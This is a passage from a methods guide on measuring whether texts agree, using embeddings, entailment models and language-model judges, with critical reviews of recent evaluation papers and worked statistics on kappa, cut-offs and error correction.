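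On difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer. Comparing two answers was evidently much easier for these models than working out which answer was right. Grades from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model could pick correct options that it could not produce itself.

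Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When recent models graded with the reference answer, they agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did. Without the reference, the strongest judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, so these results are good evidence that judges can recognise a match, but they don't show that the references are correct.

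The result applies to specific questions with one correct answer. Removing questions that didn't fit this description cut the two datasets by more than half. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Matching an answer to a reference can also be harder than checking it directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a program can find the loop more easily than it can compare the drawing with a reference.

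Longer interpretive texts are harder to compare. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) asked experienced teachers to compare comments, some about pupils' mathematical reasoning and others giving feedback on essays. The comments averaged about 140 words, and some came from teachers and others from language models. Each participating teacher saw three comments on the same material and picked the one whose ideas differed most, because such choices are easier to make consistently than ratings on a scale.

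The researchers then compared 36 automatic methods with the experts' choices. If p and q are the probabilities that the experts and the method give to each comment being the odd one out, the distance between them is:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for none.

| Method | Distance, mathematics | Distance, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
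| Cosine, 16 embedding models | 0.650–0.653 | 0.481–0.490 |
| LDA, a topic model | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| BERTopic, a topic model | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge did best on both sets, but the table exaggerates how badly cosine did. Cosine scores pairs, so Nam and colleagues had to convert the scores into probabilities:

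P(odd one out) = 1 − (similarity to the other two) / (sum of all three similarities)

Suppose two comments have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.85 with a third. The third is the least similar, but the formula that converts cosines to probabilities gives it only 0.36. Even if every expert chose the third comment, the distance between their choices and the formula's probabilities would be 0.63, barely better than the 0.65 for equal probabilities. The same conversion may explain part of the gap between the two ways of using GPT-4.1.

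Further results in the paper suggest that cosine similarity really did do badly on the mathematics comments. Removing the directions the embeddings have most in common made every model do worse than assigning equal probabilities. On the essays, a different adjustment brought the best embedding model to 0.415, much closer to the judge. Embeddings were also sensitive to style. When the researchers rewrote two casual comments more formally without changing their content, the similarity scores of five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those of the two judges changed by no more than 5%.

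The judge was still far from reliable. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 70.6% of the mathematics triplets that experts found easy and 44.1% of the hard ones (an appendix gives 73.4% and 35.0%). Guessing would match 33%. The judge's results also depended heavily on its prompt. Adding background information raised its distance on the essays from 0.374 to 0.455, slightly worse than BLEU. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend using such a judge to choose what people should review, rather than to replace them.

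### A mentioned error and an asserted one

A capable judge can still produce a misleading result if it is told to answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a case from the author's own research. Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, while in others each agent read everything the other two wrote.

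The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each output with six facts and flagged any fact that a statement in the output contradicted. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge would flag the destination, even though the planner had noticed the mistake. The average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. Rodrigues concluded that agents were spreading errors to one another, having made the same argument in a June 2026 preprint using earlier data.

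In October 2026, Rodrigues had three other models relabel the saved outputs. This time, the judges had to distinguish wrong values asserted in an output from those only attributed to someone else.

| Average share of the six facts | No messages | All outputs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 |
| Wrong value mentioned, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 |
| – attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 |
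| – asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 |

Sharing messages greatly increased how often agents mentioned wrong values, but not how often they asserted them. Among 50 outputs by the other two agents, the judges found that 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. Under the original scoring, an agent that ignored other agents' mistakes would have scored better than one that pointed them out.

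Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim that errors spread. The preprint's runs can't be checked because they saved only the judge's summaries, not the agents' outputs.

No person has yet checked the new labels behind the corrected figures, and only ten trials had shared messages. In a later set of 40 trials for each condition, sharing messages lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 when two judges had to agree on a label, but raised it by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. The direction of any small effect is therefore uncertain, but both changes are far smaller than the original rise of 0.265. The fix cost only $2.71 for 5,757 calls.

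### Rewording the judge's instructions

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on how its safety policy is worded. The judges read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version was equivalent to the original in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

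Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that background rate:

excess flips = verdicts changed by rewording − verdicts changed by rerunning

As a control, they also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Changed by rerunning | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Changed from strict to lenient |
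|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The paper's headline figure is that equivalent rewordings changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate, though its results include a higher figure of 10.4% for Gemini when the sentence structure changed. An effect of that size could easily decide a close comparison between two agents. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess verdict changes under this policy but the most under a second one, so a judge that is stable with one set of instructions may not be with another.

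Weng and colleagues also write that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but their figures don't support this. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, several times as many as rewording it did, and almost all of those changes were from unsafe to safe. They rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile" because 31% of the verdicts it changed under equivalent policies were in clear cases. But it changed no more verdicts after rewording than after a rerun, so most of those changes were probably random. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce these random changes.

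Unreadable replies can also distort the results. Gemini often returned badly formatted replies, and counting each as a changed verdict would raise its excess flips from 7.6% to 26.6%. In one of Rodrigues's later tests, a judge wrote out its reasoning first and ran out of space, leaving at least one label unreadable in 442 of 648 replies. The analysis counted the missing labels as "no error", which made sharing messages appear to reduce mentions of wrong values. Evaluators should report unreadable replies separately and give judges enough space to finish.

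### Comparing the three methods

| | Entailment model | Stance labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Two runs per pair; a small model fits on one graphics card | One label per text | One call per pair, or two to check both orders |
| Length of text | Best for single sentences; longer texts need splitting | Any length, if the text takes one clear position | Long texts are possible, but agreement with experts is weaker when the texts need interpretation |
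| Needs a stated question? | No, but a stated conclusion helps | Yes, with a named target | Yes, in practice |
| Typical error | Calls texts neutral when they agree but differ in detail | Misses an implied stance, or loses a condition | Answers a different question from the one the evaluator meant |

The number of texts often determines which method is affordable. Labeling 1,000 texts takes 1,000 labels, but comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. At the price per text that Li and colleagues paid for GPT-5.6, the labels would cost about $1.30 and the comparisons about $650 or more, since each comparison includes two texts. Grading avoids this problem because each answer needs only one comparison, with its reference.

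The methods also work well together. In a public consultation with 1,000 responses, a model could first label everyone's stance on the main proposal. A judge could then compare the conditions and reasons in a sample of pairs with the same label, to check whether those people want the same thing. With little compute, an entailment model could check all 1,000 responses against a few specific sentences, such as "The proposal should apply only to new buildings".

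## How to check a measure before relying on it

An evaluator can test a measure of agreement on a few hundred texts before using it on thousands. The same procedure works for overlap scores, embeddings, entailment models and language-model judges:

1. Take some of the texts the measure will have to handle. Write a faithful paraphrase and several reversed versions of each, and count how often the paraphrase gets the higher score.
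2. Score texts that share only a topic, to get a baseline.
3. Have people label a random sample of real pairs.
4. Choose any cut-off on one part of that sample and test it on the rest.
5. Report how often the measure wrongly accepts a pair and how often it wrongly rejects one, separately for texts of different lengths.

The first two steps take little effort and can rule out a poor measure early, but only the last three show how many mistakes it makes on real texts.

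### Paraphrases against reversals

Each reversed version should change only one thing, so that the evaluator can see which changes the measure misses. Suppose a text reads, "The panel approved model X after it beat model Y on 12 of 15 tests."

| Change | Reversed version | Question whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The panel did not approve model X after it beat model Y on 12 of 15 tests. | Did the panel approve model X? |
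| Number | The panel approved model X after it beat model Y on 14 of 15 tests. | How many tests did model X win? |
| Name | The panel approved model Z after it beat model Y on 12 of 15 tests. | Which model did the panel approve? |
| Roles | The panel approved model X after model Y beat it on 12 of 15 tests. | Which model won more tests? |
| Verdict word | The panel rejected model X after it beat model Y on 12 of 15 tests. | Did the panel approve model X? |

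A paraphrase could be "Having won 12 of its 15 tests against model Y, model X got the panel's go-ahead." The last column matters because a change is a reversal only if it alters the answer to the evaluator's question. If the question is whether the panel approved model X, the version with 14 tests still agrees with the original.

The result is the share of comparisons in which the paraphrase outscores the reversed version, with ties counting as half. A share of 50% means the measure does no better than guessing, and a lower share means it usually scores the reversal higher. About half of the original texts should contain a negation, so that removing "not" reverses a text as often as adding it does. Otherwise a measure could pass by treating every "not" as a sign of disagreement. Some existing sets of contradictions have this flaw and can be solved from one text alone.

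Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, ran a similar test on 18 measures, some for text and some for program code. The texts were short programming requests from the website Stack Overflow. A program altered each request by substituting synonyms, substituting antonyms, or adding or removing a negation. The researchers kept the 1,563 requests for which all the changes worked, and checked a sample of 163 pairs of each kind by hand. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

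| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, cosine | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| text-embedding-3-large, cosine | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

BLEU, BERTScore and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored negated requests higher than requests with synonyms. The two language models clearly separated the two kinds of request. A single combined figure would hide how results varied with the kind of change. For example, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored antonyms below synonyms but negations above them.

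These averages don't show how often each measure got a comparison right. Every request had both a synonym version and a negated one, so the researchers could have counted wins request by request. The program also replaced words without checking that the synonyms fitted, which may be why GPT-4o gave those pairs only 0.72. (The table leaves out texts with shuffled words, because the paper describes them as equivalent to the originals in one place and different in another. It also leaves out ROUGE-L, whose reported score of 0.00 for shuffled texts can't be right, since any shared word gives a score above 0.)

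The paper's headline claim is that some embeddings identified opposites as similar up to 99.9% of the time. The figure is actually an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between a model called CodeBERT's embeddings of programs before and after an edit that changed what they did. An average score isn't an error rate, although here any cut-off below 0.9 would have counted at least 99% of the pairs as similar.

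### Changing the distance

Nikiema and colleagues blame much of the trouble on cosine. They report that using the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the same embeddings improved results by 24% to 66%. This repair can't work for embeddings that all have the same length, as those from most models for comparing texts do. If the length is 1, then:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

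The distance falls as the cosine rises, so the two measures rank any set of pairs in the same order. A cosine of 0.95 always corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and a cosine of 0.85 to a distance of 0.55. If a reversed text has a higher cosine than a paraphrase, it also has a shorter distance.

The paper's results for text fit this. For all four text embedding models, switching to Euclidean distance changed the average score of the altered requests by no more than 0.03, and the change was upwards. The 24% to 66% comes from CodeBERT's embeddings of programs, which can differ in length:

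| Pair of programs | Cosine | Score from Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same behavior, different variable names or layout | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Altered behavior | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Solutions to different problems | 0.966 | 0.331 |

Scores fell by 24% for altered programs and 66% for different problems, but they also fell by 31% for equivalent programs. Euclidean distance separated unrelated programs from the rest much more clearly, but it still scored altered programs higher than equivalent ones, so it didn't fix the reversals.

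In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) handle a similar change of formula correctly. They replaced cosine with Tanimoto similarity, which equals cos / (2 − cos) for embeddings of length 1. Scores fell by about 8 points, but the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.998, so they concluded that the new formula did not affect their comparisons.

### Training against contradictions

Retraining an embedding model can change the order of the pairs. Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, trained a small model on sets of three texts: a reference, a correct candidate and an incorrect one that contradicts the reference. The training loss has the same form as the one for Hoche and colleagues' encoder, but it reaches 0 only if the correct candidate's cosine is higher than the incorrect one's by at least 1, instead of 0.2. MATCHA uses the contradictions only in training and scores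 a new text with a single cosine between that text and the reference, although the abstract describes it as measuring both closeness to the reference and distance from a generated contradiction.

Li and colleagues compared it with other measures on several datasets, including true and false answers from TruthfulQA. In the table below, the gap is the average difference in score between true and false answers, with every measure rescaled from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 here averages over two labels, correct and incorrect.

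| Measure | True answers | False answers | Gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | −0.30 | −0.63 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| MATCHA | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The MATCHA abstract reports improvements of 18.38% over ROUGE-L and 20.82% over BERTScore on TruthfulQA. These figures are differences between the gaps, in percentage points, so they don't mean that MATCHA got 18% or 21% more answers right. A measure can widen its gap just by spreading out its scores.

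The macro-F1 figures are closer to what an evaluator needs, but they use the middle of each scale as the cut-off. BERTScore scores nearly every pair above 0.5, so it accepted everything, which produces a macro-F1 of 0.33 when half of the answers are correct. A cut-off between 0.81 and 0.84 would have been fairer. MATCHA's lead over BLEURT, 0.61 to 0.56, is a more realistic estimate of its advantage, but a macro-F1 of 0.61 still means many mistakes.

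The paper's first example also shows why the order of the scores matters more than the gap. The reference is "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption." BERTScore gives 0.82 to "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" and 0.77 to "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth". The scores are in the right order, though Li and colleagues object that they are too close. If the order were right for nearly every pair, a well-placed cut-off would work. In the test with Stack Overflow requests, the order was often wrong because the reversed texts were near copies. A published result from one kind of text therefore can't replace a test on the evaluator's own texts.

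### Answers with increasing numbers of errors

Some evaluators need a score that reflects how much of a text is wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, built from 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each answer, then produced four versions with progressively more of the facts changed. A good measure should score each version lower than the one before.

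Scores should fall as errors increase, so a perfect rank correlation here is −1. Measures that split an answer into separate claims and check each claim came close, with correlations between −0.94 and −0.96. Six language-model judges that scored whole answers reached −0.70 to −0.86. These judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and most of them are now old.

One of the paper's examples suggests another reason for the difference. The question is who the United States won its independence from. The first altered answer moves the Declaration of Independence to August 5, the second also moves it to 1781, and the third adds further errors. Only the fourth changes British rule to Spanish rule. A judge that gave the first three full marks would be right about who the United States won its independence from, but the test would count this against it. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge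 that some changes leave the core answer intact and that others make an answer contradict itself. Someone should therefore read the altered texts and remove both kinds before scoring.

They also recommend adding changes that should *not* lower the score, since some entailment models give higher scores when meaningless sentences are added. Scoring a copy of each paraphrase with such sentences added is enough to test for this.

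### A baseline from the same topic

A high score means little without a baseline, as the cosines above 0.99 for Reddit answers showed. *RECOM* (2026) reports a random baseline for word overlap. Five models averaged ROUGE-1 scores between 0.22 and 0.25 across 11,528 Reddit posts when the researchers kept the best match for each answer. The random baseline was between 0.13 and 0.17, more than half of each model's score.

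Random pairs of texts can make a measure look better than it is, because they usually differ in topic as well as in what they say. In Li and colleagues' results, one ordinary embedding model gave an average cosine of 0.09 for unrelated image captions, 0.63 for false answers to TruthfulQA questions and 0.71 for true answers. An evaluator who knew only the caption figure might choose a cut-off of 0.4 and accept most of the false answers.

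The baseline should therefore come from texts that share a topic but don't answer the question in the same way. If you are comparing recommendations about releasing a model, the baseline can include descriptions of its safety tests that make no recommendation. The reversed texts from step 1 provide a second, harder baseline.

### Labels from people

The labeled sample should be drawn at random from the pairs the measure will compare, because reversed texts written for a test are much harder than most real ones. At least two people should label each pair, answering the same written question without seeing the measure's scores or each other's labels. Their agreement shows how clear the task is and how well a measure could reasonably do.

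The share of pairs on which a measure and a person agree is a misleading summary if most pairs have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if each labeler assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of each label.

In an invented example, people label 200 pairs and find that 150 agree. A cosine cut-off and a language-model judge label the same pairs.

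| | Accepted, of the 150 that agree | Accepted, of the 50 others | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | 150 | 50 | 75% | 0 |
| Cosine cut-off | 140 | 40 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Judge | 138 | 6 | 91% | 0.77 |

The cosine cut-off correctly classifies 140 agreeing pairs and 10 non-agreeing pairs, or 75% of the 200 pairs. Answering "agree" every time would also score 75%. The cut-off accepts 90% of all pairs and people accept 75%, so by chance both would accept 0.90 × 0.75 of the pairs and both would reject 0.10 × 0.25, which gives an expected chance agreement (p_e) of 0.70. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.17. The judge matches people on 91% of the pairs and accepts 72%, so its p_e is 0.61 and its kappa is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

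Kappa can also show that human labels are unreliable. Gharsallah and colleagues asked two people to compare errors written by a language model with errors written by an expert, without saying which were which. Excluding the plain paraphrases, the two gave the same verdict on 41 of 80 comparisons, or 51%. But they chose "both are good" so often that they would have matched on about 45% by chance, and kappa was only 0.11. The finding that the model's errors were about as good as the expert's therefore rests on unreliable judgments.

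A high correlation with human ratings is not enough either. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Han and colleagues tested 54 language-model judges on 1,994 answers, each graded by three trained people as wrong, partly right or right. The graders' average kappa with one another was 0.80. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual people about as well as people did, or better. Han and colleagues also tried stricter and looser definitions of "about as well", which gave counts from 18 to 33.

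For most evaluators, the human kappa on their own task is a better standard than a general label such as "substantial agreement". Kappa also changes with the share of pairs that agree, even if the measure's error rates stay the same. If half of the pairs in the invented example agreed, the same error rates would give kappas of 0.13 for the cosine cut-off and 0.80 for the judge.

### Choosing a cut-off

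If an evaluator tries many cut-offs on a set of labeled pairs and keeps the best one, that cut-off will usually look more accurate on those pairs than on new ones. The evaluator should therefore choose the cut-off on one part of the labeled sample and measure its accuracy on another. All versions of the same original text should stay in the same part. With few labels, the evaluator can divide the sample into five parts, choose the cut-off on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

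Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, skipped the second half of this step. They had language models find the main hypothesis in scientific papers and used cosine similarity to decide whether the extracted sentences matched the ones experts chose. To set the cut-off, they labeled some extractions as correct or incorrect, tried every value from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and kept 0.89, which had the highest F1 (0.72). They then used that cut-off to score all the hypotheses in the study.

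Koneru and colleagues labeled examples and searched for a cut-off, which was better than picking a round number. But they measured the F1 of 0.72 on the same labels they used to choose the cut-off, and they don't say how many there were. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the extractions was correct. If that share is p, accepting every extraction gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.67 when half are correct and 0.72 when 56% are. The cut-off may therefore be only slightly better than no cut-off.

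In one of the paper's examples, the experts hypothesized that an alternative option would have a "competing, covert influence" on participants. The model extracted a sentence that also mentions "competing covert influences" but is about how people respond to political conspiracy statements. The cut-off correctly rejected the sentence, but its cosine similarity of 0.875 was only 0.015 too low to pass.

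These doubts matter because some of the study's differences are small. The average F1 for hypotheses was 0.47 when the models read ten retrieved paragraphs and 0.49 when they read twenty. Scoring errors could easily produce or hide a difference that small. They are much less likely to explain the gap between 0.50 for the best realistic method and 0.73 for models given the correct paragraph.

A cut-off that works on one set of questions can also fail on another, as ROUGE-L's did on trivia and on harder factual questions. The test part should therefore include every kind of task the evaluator plans to use the measure on. A judge may not need a numerical cut-off, but its prompt plays a similar role. The evaluator should settle the prompt's wording before the final test, since even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change some verdicts.

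### Errors in both directions

Two numbers describe a measure's mistakes better than accuracy does: the share of agreeing pairs that it rejects and the share of other pairs that it accepts. In the invented example, the cosine cut-off rejects 7% of the agreeing pairs and accepts 80% of the others. The judge rejects a similar share of the agreeing pairs (8%) but accepts only 12% of the others.

Whether false matches or missed matches matter more depends on the task. A program that releases a decision without human review whenever several models agree should rarely accept a false match. Someone grading long answers against short references should worry at least as much about rejecting correct answers as about accepting wrong ones.

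Reporting the errors by length shows whether the measure works equally well on long and short texts. Suppose that in 75 of the 150 agreeing pairs the two texts are about equally long, and that in the other 75 one is at least three times as long as the other. If the judge wrongly rejects 2 of the pairs with similar lengths and 10 of the others, its error rates are 3% and 13%, although the overall rate is 8%. A model that writes longer answers would then look less accurate than it is. The same check is useful for other features that differ between the systems being compared, such as language or format.

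### Correcting an agreement rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the real level of agreement in a large set of unlabeled pairs. Let s be the share of agreeing pairs that the measure accepts and f the share of other pairs that it accepts. If t is the true share of agreeing pairs, the measure will accept s × t + f × (1 − t) of all pairs. Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

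Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the cosine cut-off, s is 140/150 = 0.933 and f is 40/50 = 0.80. For the judge, s is 0.92 and f is 0.12.

| Measure | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine cut-off | 90% | 75% |
| Cosine cut-off | 92% | 90% |
| Judge | 72% | 75% |
| Judge | 74% | 77.5% |

The cosine cut-off would give an agreement rate of 80% if no pairs agreed and 93% if all of them did. Because this range is only 13 points wide, small random changes in the observed rate have a large effect on the corrected estimate. A two-point rise in the observed rate raises the cosine-based estimate by 15 points and the judge-based estimate by 2.5.

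The error rates are also estimates, and with only 50 disagreeing pairs in the sample, f could easily be off by five points. If the cosine cut-off's f were really 0.75 or 0.85, an observed rate of 90% would correspond to a true rate of 82% or 60%. The same error in the judge's f would leave its estimate between 73% and 76%. The correction is therefore unreliable for a measure that accepts nearly every pair.

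The correction also assumes that the measure makes mistakes at the same rates on the new pairs as on the labeled ones. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% suggests that this assumption may be false. For example, an observed rate of 95% would give the cosine cut-off a corrected rate of 112%. To compare two models whose answers differ in length or style, the evaluator needs a separate labeled sample and separate error rates for each model.

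### How many pairs to label

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. Tran and colleagues studied programs that split a compound sentence into separate claims. They compared two scores that measure the result against a reference, Jaccard and one based on cosines from the embedding model BGE-large. To find out which score better reflected human preferences, they asked people to choose the better output in 82 pairs where the two scores disagreed.

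People agreed with the cosine-based score 45 times and with Jaccard 34 times, with 3 ties. If the scores were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 26% of the time. Tran and colleagues also report rank correlations with human preferences of 0.134 for the cosine-based score and −0.134 for Jaccard. These correlations add no evidence because they come from the same counts, with (45 − 34) / 82 = 0.134. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to settle the question.

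Choosing only pairs on which the scores disagree is an efficient way to compare the scores, though it can't show how often either one is wrong overall. This sample has too few pairs. If people really prefer the cosine-based score's choice 57% of the time, as they did here, a study would need about 400 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

The paper also says that the cosine-based score "outperforms" Jaccard by 15 to 32 points, but this only means that it gives the same outputs higher scores. Some of the increase is justified, because Jaccard gives little credit when an output replaces "she" with the person's name. But a cosine-based score would also be higher if it gave too much credit to wrong claims, and BGE-large did far worse than guessing on Blair and colleagues' hard triplets.

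*CREDENCE* contains a good pair of scientific claims for testing this. They differ only in whether the expression of a gene is "delaying" or "causing" the degeneration of certain neurons, and the evidence supports one and refutes the other. Tran and colleagues use the pair to show that splitting claims helps a fact-checking model. Testing their score on a few hundred similar pairs, each with a faithful paraphrase, would show whether it distinguishes such claims.
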